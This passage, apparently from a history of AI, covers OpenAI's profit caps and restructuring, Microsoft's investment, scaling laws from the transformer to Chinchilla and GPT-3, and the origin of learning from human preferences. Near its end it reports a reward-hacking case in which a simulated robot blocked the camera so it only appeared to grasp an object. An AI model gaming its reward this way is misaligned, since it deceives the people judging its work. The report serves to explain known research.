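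OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that without a cap, shareholders would have an incentive to "capture value without bound" and might risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. But a cap can weaken that incentive only as returns approach it, so an investor who has made five times the original stake wants more profit just as much as a shareholder in any other company. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote in July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic."

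OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors, and it seems to have done so. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft sought $92 billion on a total investment of about $13 billion, or roughly seven times its money. If "target" means the same here as in Michigan's documents, $92 billion was Microsoft's cap. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* adds that the figure was to rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate it would double about every four years, so as a cap it would not limit a patient investor much.

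Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor signed an agreement that the charter came first, even at the expense of their investment.

### Why Microsoft paid

Microsoft first dealt with OpenAI as a supplier of computing. In 2016 it offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Most of what is known about their later dealings comes from exhibits in Musk's lawsuit. GeekWire, a technology news site, examined more than 200 of them. Musk's lawyers chose many of these exhibits to support his case, so they may not be representative of what Microsoft's executives thought.

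In 2017 Musk asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for 10,000 servers for the Dota project. Jason Zander, a Microsoft executive, wanted the publicity but refused to "take a complete bath" on the cost. OpenAI then bought the computing power from Google, its main rival.

Microsoft's executives had doubts about OpenAI in early 2018. Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI." Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs." On March 7, Scott also wondered whether OpenAI's donors knew of its commercial plans, GeekWire reported when he testified. He could not imagine that they had funded an open project so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back."

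Scott's view had changed by June 12, 2019, when he wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates. The email became public through the government's antitrust case against Google, according to Confino (2024) in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*. Much of the email, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), is blacked out, but in the legible part Scott says he was wrong to dismiss the game-playing programs as stunts. Google, DeepMind and OpenAI had built data centers, chips and software for very large models, and could use them for language as well as games.

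Microsoft had taken about six months to copy BERT, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. It had Google's design to work from, but its computing systems were not good enough. Google had meanwhile put BERT to use, and one measure of how well its search engine answered questions had just risen by ten percentage points. Scott concluded in an email that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood to explain "why I want us to do this."

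Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead. Nadella and Scott prevailed, and in July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. In return, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and gained a commercial license to its technology. OpenAI would spend part of the money on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Hood expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Azure revenue would be worth far more to Microsoft than any capped profit.

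The exhibits reported by GeekWire suggest that Microsoft had the power to steer OpenAI. Major decisions, including changes to the company's structure, needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could veto them alone. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, written by a scholar of nonprofits, argues that Microsoft lacked this power because it had no seat on the board.

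In March 2021, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI. In April 2022, while considering another $10 billion, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire's report of his testimony. IBM had bought the operating system for its personal computers from Microsoft in the 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. Nadella thus feared falling behind OpenAI as well as Google.

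This fear seems to explain Microsoft's investments better than enthusiasm for AGI does. Scott's email concerned products such as search and Gmail, and the public part does not mention AGI. OpenAI felt the commercial pressure. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in notes from 2022 that the company's most-cited goal that year was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had told her the goal was important for getting Microsoft's next investment.

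### What replaced the cap in 2025

Later investors wanted the profit caps removed. Mint reports that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more traditional company without those caps. After a further round, investors could reportedly reclaim a total of $26.6 billion, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*.

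OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who were reviewing the change, wanted the nonprofit to keep control. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control (OpenAI, 2025), and the restructuring took effect on October 28.

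The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated mission as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, now holds ordinary shares, and OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that all shareholders benefit in proportion from any rise in value. Their returns are no longer capped. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, and OpenAI valued Microsoft's 27% stake at about $135 billion.

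Whether this was a good trade for the nonprofit depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose, to simplify, that all the old caps added up to $500 billion and that the nonprofit received only what was left over:

| Total returns | Nonprofit's share, old rule | Nonprofit's share, at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

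The new rule is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is merely one of the world's most valuable companies, but much worse if AGI produces the "orders of magnitude more value" that OpenAI predicted in 2019, the outcome the cap was meant for. The Foundation will receive some extra shares if the company reaches a certain valuation, which narrows the gap. By December 2026, the Foundation was the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

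Obsolete quoted Altman's explanation that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort." The cap did make sense as a way to share the profits of a monopoly. But OpenAI had also defended it as a restraint on dangerous deployment, and that argument becomes stronger when there are several competitors.

The effect on control is harder to judge. Taylor (2025), writing as chair of OpenAI's board, said in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit "remains in control." According to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, the nonprofit has exclusive authority to appoint and remove the company's directors, and the company must put public safety and security above its shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, by critics of the change, counters that the mission used to outrank profit in every decision and now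 does so only in decisions about safety and security. It also describes the nonprofit's power to dismiss directors as non-exclusive.

The two boards have nearly the same members. OpenAI Report Card, another critical review, found that in October 2026 two of the Foundation's 11 directors did not also sit on the company's board. One was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher appointed that September. Directors who serve on both boards may find it difficult to overrule decisions they made at the company.

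Under the earlier terms with Microsoft, OpenAI's board could have ended Microsoft's access to future models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. An independent panel now has to confirm any such declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights to the technology through 2032 regardless.

### Did any of these structures slow development?

None of these arrangements appears to have delayed an AI system. DeepMind's board of nine was never formed, and the lab produced AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero while its founders were seeking more independence. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise in its charter. It meant the capped-profit company to speed up its work, since it announced the company along with a decision to "scale much faster than we'd planned."

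OpenAI's board could not slow the company without knowing what it was doing. Directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley testified that they learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from social media. Altman said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he probably had not emailed the directors about that release.

A year later, on November 17, 2023, the nonprofit board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had no vote, but over the weekend it prepared a new subsidiary to employ him and anyone who followed him, at a cost that Nadella later put at roughly $25 billion. Altman also discussed candidates for a new board with Microsoft's executives, who rejected some of them. He returned to OpenAI within five days. The directors had not dismissed him to slow research, so this did not directly test whether they could slow it.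 But despite their full legal control, they could not uphold the dismissal once the staff could move to Microsoft.

A stricter arrangement might have slowed OpenAI by deterring investors. If Hood was right, the 2019 cap was too high to do that. Later investors did object to the limits, and they made their investment conditional on removing them.

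## Scaling: from the transformer to GPT-3

By 2020 OpenAI was training language models on a GPU cluster that Microsoft supplied. The largest, GPT-3, had almost the same design as GPT-2, announced the year before, but more than 100 times as many parameters. Researchers call this approach scaling. They take a method that already works and use more parameters, data and training compute, without first looking for a better method.

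People often run together three claims about scaling:

1. A model's error falls predictably as its parameters, data and compute grow. A formula for this fall is a scaling law.
2. Useful abilities follow from lower error.
3. Making known methods much larger is enough, or nearly enough, to reach general intelligence. This is the scaling hypothesis.

The claims that a scaling law holds, that a program is useful, and that it matches human ability each need their own evidence. A scaling law could hold for a program that predicts text very well but is useless for anything else, and a very useful program could still fall far short of a person.

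### The transformer

Most large language models since 2018 use the transformer, a neural network design from Google. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for translation, which most leading systems then did with recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a running summary after each word. Because it must finish each word before starting the next, it makes poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. The summary also has to retain information from the start of a long text through many updates.

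The transformer replaces the running summary with attention, which connects every word directly to every other word. To translate "The dog chased the ball until it got tired" into French, a system has to work out what "it" refers to, because the pronoun is *il* for the dog and *elle* for the ball.

The network represents each word as a list of numbers, 512 of them in the standard version. From this list it computes three shorter ones, called the query, the key and the value, with weights that it learns in training. It then compares the query of "it" with the key of every word by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. A high total marks a word as relevant to "it," and that word's value holds the information to pass on. The whole calculation fits in one formula:

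Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) × V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values of all the words, and QKᵀ is the table of all the totals. Each key contains *d* = 64 numbers, so the network divides every total by √*d*, which is 8. Softmax, which AlexNet also used, then turns the results into weights that add up to 1. Without the division, large totals would push softmax into a range where its slope is almost zero, and training would stall.

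Suppose the totals for "dog," "chased" and "ball" are 24, 8 and 16, and ignore the other words. Dividing by 8 gives 3, 1 and 2, and softmax turns these into 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The output for "it" is then:

0.67 × value of "dog" + 0.09 × value of "chased" + 0.24 × value of "ball"

Most of the information that "it" receives now comes from the word "dog". The network does this eight times in parallel with different weights and repeats the process over several layers, with ordinary fully connected layers in between. Attention alone ignores word order, so the transformer also adds numbers that mark each word's position.

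Each layer can process all the words in a sentence, or in many sentences, at once. It does this with a few large matrix multiplications, which suit GPUs well. But the number of comparisons between words grows with the square of the text's length, from 1 million for 1,000 words to 4 million for 2,000.

Vaswani and colleagues trained the large version of their transformer in three and a half days on a single machine with eight GPUs. On a standard English-to-German test, it scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The previous best score was 26.4, from a combination of several models that had used more than three times as much training compute. A smaller transformer also beat the previous best after 12 hours of training.

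### Learning by predicting text

Even a fast design like the transformer needs training data. AlexNet had ImageNet's hand-checked labels, but most language tasks had nothing comparable. Pretraining avoids this problem because ordinary text already contains the answers. The model reads part of a passage, predicts what comes next, and compares its prediction with what the writer wrote.

The unit of prediction is the token, a common word or a piece of a longer one. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and its error, usually called the loss, is:

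loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token. If the probability is one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. Guessing evenly among the 50,257 tokens in OpenAI's vocabulary gives a loss of 10.8. A model can reduce its loss partly by learning grammar, but it also needs a fact to complete "The capital of France is" and some arithmetic to complete "17 + 25 =".

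#### GPT-1 and BERT

In 2018 Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, including Ilya Sutskever, applied this idea to a 12-layer transformer in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They first trained the model, now known as GPT-1, to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books, including adventure and romance novels. They then fine-tuned it, training it further on a smaller set of labeled examples for each task. GPT-1 improved on the best previous results in 9 of 12 tests. It chose the right ending for a short story 86.5% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the best earlier system. It did worse than an earlier system on one test that had only 2,490 examples.

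Google published *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) a few months later. BERT learned to use the context on both sides of a word, while GPT-1 used only what came before. It scored 80.5% on GLUE, a collection of language tests, compared with 72.8% for GPT-1. Microsoft took about six months to copy it. Reading in both directions helps a model analyze a finished sentence, but a model that reads from left to right can continue a text, which turned out to be more important.

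| Model | Date | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (OpenAI) | June 2018 | just over 100 million | more than 7,000 books |
| BERT (Google) | October 2018 | 340 million | books and Wikipedia |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 gigabytes of web pages |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages |

#### GPT-2 and its staged release

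For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages linked in well-rated posts on the discussion site Reddit, an easy way to find text that people thought worth reading. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the model wrote coherent paragraphs and could do some translation, summarizing and question answering without training for those tasks. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford and others contrasted this with the field's existing systems, which they called "narrow experts." But GPT-2 was a weak generalist. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), noted that GPT-2 got 4% on one test of factual questions.

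In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 because it feared malicious uses, and released a version 8% of the size. Its founders had privately planned for such exceptions to open publication since 2015, and this was the first famous one. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI switched in May to a "staged release" of increasingly large versions. It released one about a quarter of the full size, then a version half the full size in August, while selected research institutions studied the complete model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explained that the intervals gave OpenAI time to analyze risks and benefits before each step.

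OpenAI said in August that misuse of the half-size version could still change its plans. On November 5 it released the full model, which it had withheld for less than nine months. OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019) gave the detection of machine-written text as one reason for the release. OpenAI expected the issues to grow with larger models, so it treated GPT-2 partly as practice for handling them.

### Measuring the returns to scale

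A power law is the simplest formula for how error falls with size:

error = constant × size^(−exponent)

Every tenfold increase in size then cuts the error by the same proportion. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this gives a straight line that researchers can extend to sizes they have not yet tried.

#### Baidu's measurements in 2017

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at Baidu made the first broad measurement of scaling in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They took good systems for four kinds of task and trained them on portions of the data that doubled in size at each step. At each step they searched for the model size that performed best. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time.

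| Task | Exponent | Fall in error from ten times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 14% |
| Translating German into English | 0.128 | 26% |
| Recognizing speech | 0.299 | 50% |
| Labeling photographs, first guess | 0.309 | 51% |
| Labeling photographs, top five guesses | 0.488 | 67% |

In every case, error fell as a power law with the amount of training data, but most exponents were well below the 0.5 or 1 that theory predicted. A better network design lowered error at every dataset size but did not increase the exponent. Two very different designs for predicting words had almost exactly the same exponent. A new design would therefore bring a one-time gain, while each doubling of the data would cut error by the same proportion.

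Hestness and colleagues also expected each line to flatten at both ends. With very little data, a system does no better than guessing, and with enough data, it reaches a level of error that more data cannot reduce. In their results, extra data reduced error most slowly in text prediction, yet companies later scaled that task the furthest.

#### OpenAI's scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did similar experiments with transformers and varied more things. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. They found three power laws for the loss, each of which applies when the other ingredients are plentiful:

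loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters

loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ D)^0.095, where D is the number of tokens in the training set

loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ C)^0.050, where C is the training compute in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The parameter count leaves out the weights that turn tokens into lists of numbers, because the results were much tidier without them. The network's shape made little difference. When Kaplan and colleagues kept the number of parameters fixed and varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few percent.

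For an example, take a model of 150 million parameters and give it ten times as many. The formula puts the loss at 2.74 before and 2.30 after:

2.30 ÷ 2.74 = 10^(−0.076) ≈ 0.84

The loss falls by 16%, and the probability that the model typically gives to the right token rises from about 6% to 10%. The gains are steady but require steeply increasing amounts of compute. Halving the loss through compute alone would take about a million times as much (2²⁰).

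Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using ten times the compute to train a model about 5.4 times as large on only about 1.9 times as much text. A larger model learns more from each token and so reaches a given loss with less text. This explains why the recommendation favors model size even though the exponent for data is higher than the one for parameters, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out looks odd at first. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that big models "may be more important than big data."

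#### Training compute from parameters and tokens

The same paper gives a handy rule for training compute. As in the estimate for AlexNet, it counts a multiplication and an addition and triples them to include the gradient, here for each parameter and token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For GPT-3 this comes to:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Training GPT-3 took about 640,000 times as much computation as training AlexNet, which had needed about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP eight years earlier. Krizhevsky's two graphics cards would have taken more than 9,000 years to train GPT-3.

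#### The Chinchilla correction

OpenAI's advice on dividing the budget was wrong, and it influenced the field for about two years. Most large models of the period trained on roughly 300 billion tokens regardless of their size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the advice at DeepMind with more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division in three ways, and all three showed that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. In the formula below, *a* and *b* are the exponents of the best division:

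best number of parameters ∝ C^a, best number of tokens ∝ C^b

| Estimate | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, lowest loss at each amount of compute | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, many model sizes at fixed compute | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, one formula fitted to all runs | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the difference to OpenAI's schedule for the size of training steps. Training normally takes smaller steps toward the end of a run. OpenAI had used the same schedule for all its models and measured the loss partway through, when the steps were still large. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss. OpenAI's models were also smaller, many under 100 million parameters, and the best trade-off shifts slightly as models grow.

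DeepMind then tested its advice. It had already built Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. It used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% right and Gopher got 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in 4. This compares only one pair of large models, but the difference is big, and the smaller model is also cheaper to run.

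The formula they fitted has a term for each ingredient:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The 1.69 is loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. For GPT-3, the parameter term is about 0.06 and the data term about 0.25, so the model had far too little text for its size. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with 175 billion parameters should be trained on at least 3.7 trillion tokens, 12 times what OpenAI used.

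This formula also shows how misleading the earlier laws can be outside the range of the experiments. With unlimited data, it predicts that loss falls by about 17% as a model grows from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, close to the 16% in OpenAI's law. From 175 billion to 1.75 trillion parameters, it predicts a fall of about 2%, while OpenAI's law still predicts 16% because it has no fixed floor for the loss.

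Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trends had to level off. Two of their own laws contradict each other at very large scale, starting at around 10,000 of their compute units, give or take a factor of ten. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented four months later, used about 3,600 units, which was already within that range.

### What GPT-3 did with a few examples

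Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 to test whether one model could do many tasks without fine-tuning. Dario Amodei, who later left to co-found Anthropic, led the research. The team trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens. OpenAI's earlier trend relating loss to compute continued over another factor of 100 in compute, with only a slight deviation.

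Brown and colleagues gave the model its task in the prompt, the text that it then continues. A prompt could hold 2,048 tokens, which usually left room for 10 to 100 worked examples followed by a new question. The model's parameters did not change, so it kept nothing from the examples when the next prompt began. The researchers call this few-shot learning, and they also tried prompts with one example or none.

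GPT-3 learned invented words this way. One prompt explained that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and the model wrote a sentence about a little sister who got excited in a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles." Other tests gave numbers:

| Task | No examples | One example | Several examples | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% | 68.0% for a fine-tuned system that could look things up |
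| Last word of a passage | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 68.0%, previous best |
| Analogies from a college entrance exam | 53.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% | 57%, average applicant |
| Factual questions that people typed into Google | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% | 36.6% for a fine-tuned model without lookup |

Given several examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit ones, but only about a quarter of four-digit problems and a tenth of five-digit ones. Memorization explains little of this, because the team searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. The wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that the model was following some version of the procedure but making mistakes.

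GPT-3 also wrote short news articles from headlines. About 80 Americans tried to tell them from real articles and were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When a deliberately bad model wrote the articles, people were right 86% of the time. The GPT-3 article that fooled the most readers was about a split in the United Methodist Church, and 12% of readers correctly identified it.

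#### Where it failed

GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence follows from another, or whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It got fewer than half of the questions right in a reading test from Chinese high school exams. It had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a refrigerator. When it wrote longer texts, it repeated itself, drifted off topic or contradicted what it had written earlier.

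GPT-3 could almost never work out a word from its reversed spelling, succeeding 0.4% of the time even when given examples. This is probably partly because it receives text as tokens, which are often whole words, rather than as individual letters.

OpenAI tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in, and training the model again would have cost too much. The team instead compared its scores on all the questions with its scores on those that didn't overlap with the training text. Most scores barely changed, though the team marked two results as suspect in the paper.

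GPT-3's results were the strongest evidence yet for the claim that useful abilities follow from lower error. Performance rose with size on most tasks, and larger models gained more from the examples in the prompt. But no one could have predicted from the loss which tasks the models would succeed or fail at. Kaplan and colleagues had made this point before GPT-3, comparing the loss to economic growth, which is smooth and doesn't show which inventions produced it.

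The paper also warns that scaling prediction alone "is likely to hit limits," because the training weights every token equally, has no goals and includes no experience of the physical world. It suggests reinforcement learning, learning from human judgments and adding images.

### Objections to scaling

#### Diminishing returns

In January 2018 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a critique listing ten problems with deep learning, including that it needed enormous amounts of data, transferred poorly to new situations and did not distinguish causes from correlations. He asked whether deep learning was nearing its limits and argued that researchers would have to combine it with other techniques, such as explicit symbols and rules, to reach general intelligence.

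Marcus was right about the data. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens are roughly 210 billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 1,600 years to read them. Nobody disputes the diminishing returns either, since a power law with a small exponent describes them precisely. The disagreement is about whether small reductions in loss are worth their cost.

In 2020, a group of language researchers wrote that more hardware and data were "not the path forward," in a passage that Brown and colleagues quote. Doubling the size of the best models had just improved accuracy on the last-word test by only 1.5 percentage points. GPT-3 was about ten times the size of the previous record holder, or 3.4 doublings. Without examples, it scored 8 points higher, or 2.4 points per doubling. The models had different training data, so the comparison is rough, but the gain per doubling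 had clearly not collapsed. Giving GPT-3 examples in the right format added another 10 points without further training.

Marcus's argument about transfer held up less well, because GPT-3 could use the made-up word "farduddle" after one definition, which requires some transfer. His broader claim, that scaling would have to be combined with other methods, is harder to dismiss, especially as the GPT-3 paper, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", made the same prediction.

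#### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Some of GPT-3's abilities seemed to appear suddenly as the model got larger. The version with 13 billion parameters could do two-digit addition and subtraction about half the time and scored below 10% on every other kind of arithmetic. The full model was nearly perfect with two digits and good with three. In 2022 Jason Wei of Google and colleagues collected many such cases and called these abilities emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them and larger models have them. If abilities, including dangerous ones, are emergent in this sense, nobody can foresee them by studying smaller models.

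Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. A sum counts as right only if every digit is right. Suppose that a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then:

| p, accuracy on each digit | p⁵, accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

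The model's skill improves steadily, even though its score seems to jump. When Schaeffer's group gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, scores rose much more gradually.

This explains many graphs well and helps researchers anticipate an ability. It matters less to people using the model, because a sum with four correct digits out of five is useless to them. Anticipating an ability also requires someone to have thought of it beforehand and designed a finer measure for it. Few people were measuring how well language models learned from examples in a prompt before GPT-2 and GPT-3 made it interesting.

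#### Running out of text

The Chinchilla result made data the more urgent limit. By its estimates, a model with 1 trillion parameters should train on 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on 216 trillion. For GPT-3, OpenAI had filtered 45 terabytes of web text down to 570 gigabytes, about 1.3%. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of usable public text was about 300 trillion tokens and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

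Developers have several ways around this limit. They can repeat good text, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-3 on more than three passes through Wikipedia. They can also train on images, sound and video, or on text written by other models. None of these is a perfect substitute for new human writing, and repetition helps less each time. The supply of text still limits pretraining, but less strictly than the count of tokens suggests.

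### How far progress beat the forecasts

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In a similar survey in the summer of 2022, the date was about 2060. It had moved by about a year over six years that included GPT-2, GPT-3 and Chinchilla. In the autumn of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the combined forecast of 2,778 researchers was 2047.

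These answers depend heavily on the wording. Other people in the 2016 survey were asked when machines could take over every occupation, which is nearly the same question, and they answered about 120 years. The surveys are therefore better evidence of a change in mood than of a date. The surveys also covered smaller milestones, and the predicted dates for some of them have arrived. The 2016 group expected AI to write good high school essays by about 2026, and language models could do that by 2023.

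In 2021, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked 73 competitive forecasters to predict the best score on the MMLU benchmark, as Hoffmann and colleagues report. GPT-3 had scored 43.9%. On average, the forecasters predicted 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022, beating the June 2023 forecast 15 months early. The forecasters knew about GPT-3 and expected rapid improvement, but they underestimated how rapid it would be.

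This doesn't prove the scaling hypothesis. Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same compute, so part of the surprise came from using compute better. But anyone who had simply extended the scaling trends in 2020 would probably have made better predictions than most of the field.

### The three claims in 2026

Developers now routinely fit scaling laws to small models before they pay to train a large one, and they no longer follow any single recipe. Hoffmann and colleagues had worked out how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute, but a popular model also costs money every time someone uses it, so training a small model for far longer can be cheaper overall. In 2024 Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla and fewer than 2 for GPT-3.

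The link between lower error and useful abilities has also continued to hold, though no one can use it to predict which abilities will come next. But it has become less central because developers now improve models in ways that do not aim at predicting text.

The most important of these is reinforcement learning on reasoning. A pretrained model writes out its steps in solving a math or programming problem, and a program checks the final answer. Training then makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely, much as AlphaGo's self-play reinforced the moves from games it had won. Developers can use more compute for this training and for longer reasoning on each question. The training needs problems with checkable answers but no additional human writing, so it eases the shortage of text.

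OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. On Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of reasoning somewhat, because developers have put their best efforts into the reasoning models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress on the index nearly doubled in speed from April 2024, five months before o1-preview, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

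The scaling hypothesis is harder to judge, because the verdict depends on what counts as a known method. Nobody is still testing its narrow form, which held that predicting ever more text would be enough. The leading developers all added other kinds of training, as Marcus had said they would have to and as the GPT-3 paper had recommended. Marcus favored symbolic rules, but the developers used neural networks and reinforcement learning, which DeepMind had already combined to play Atari games in 2013. These methods also improved with more compute.

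That record favors a broader form of the hypothesis, in which known methods include any mixture of pretraining and reinforcement learning. It also counts against Karpathy's 2012 guess that machines would need a body and a learning method nobody had yet imagined. But if every successful addition counts as scaling after the fact, no result could ever prove the broader form wrong.

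## From predicting text to useful assistants

GPT-3 could do many tasks, but it often failed to do what a person asked. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token, and on the web an answer does not always follow a request. In an example OpenAI published in 2022, someone asks GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. Instead of answering, GPT-3 writes more requests of the same kind, including one to explain gravity to a six-year-old, which would be a sensible continuation if the text were a list of exercises.

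Skilled users got around this by writing prompts whose most likely continuation was what they wanted. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe a contest in which two of them each spent an hour looking for opening text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. The winning text helped considerably, but most people will not spend an hour on a prompt. A larger model would not have solved the problem either, because more parameters make a model better at predicting text, and the most likely text may not be an answer.

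### A method from safety research

OpenAI's solution came from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Shane Legg and Dario Amodei. They were working on a safety problem. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but nobody can write a formula for a good backflip, let alone a helpful answer. A system trained on a careless formula may collect the reward without doing what its designers wanted.

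Christiano and colleagues had the system learn the reward from people. A simulated robot moved at random, and a person watched pairs of clips a second or two long and picked the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. Reinforcement learning then trained the robot to earn a high predicted reward, and its new movements provided more clips to compare. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of labor, or $36 at the American minimum wage.

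The link between rewards and choices is a formula that *B-Pref* (2021), a later benchmark for such methods, restates. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to two clips, then:

probability that a person prefers clip 1 = e^(R₁) ÷ (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

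The method rewards whatever people judge to be good, even when they are wrong. OpenAI reported this weakness at the time. One simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

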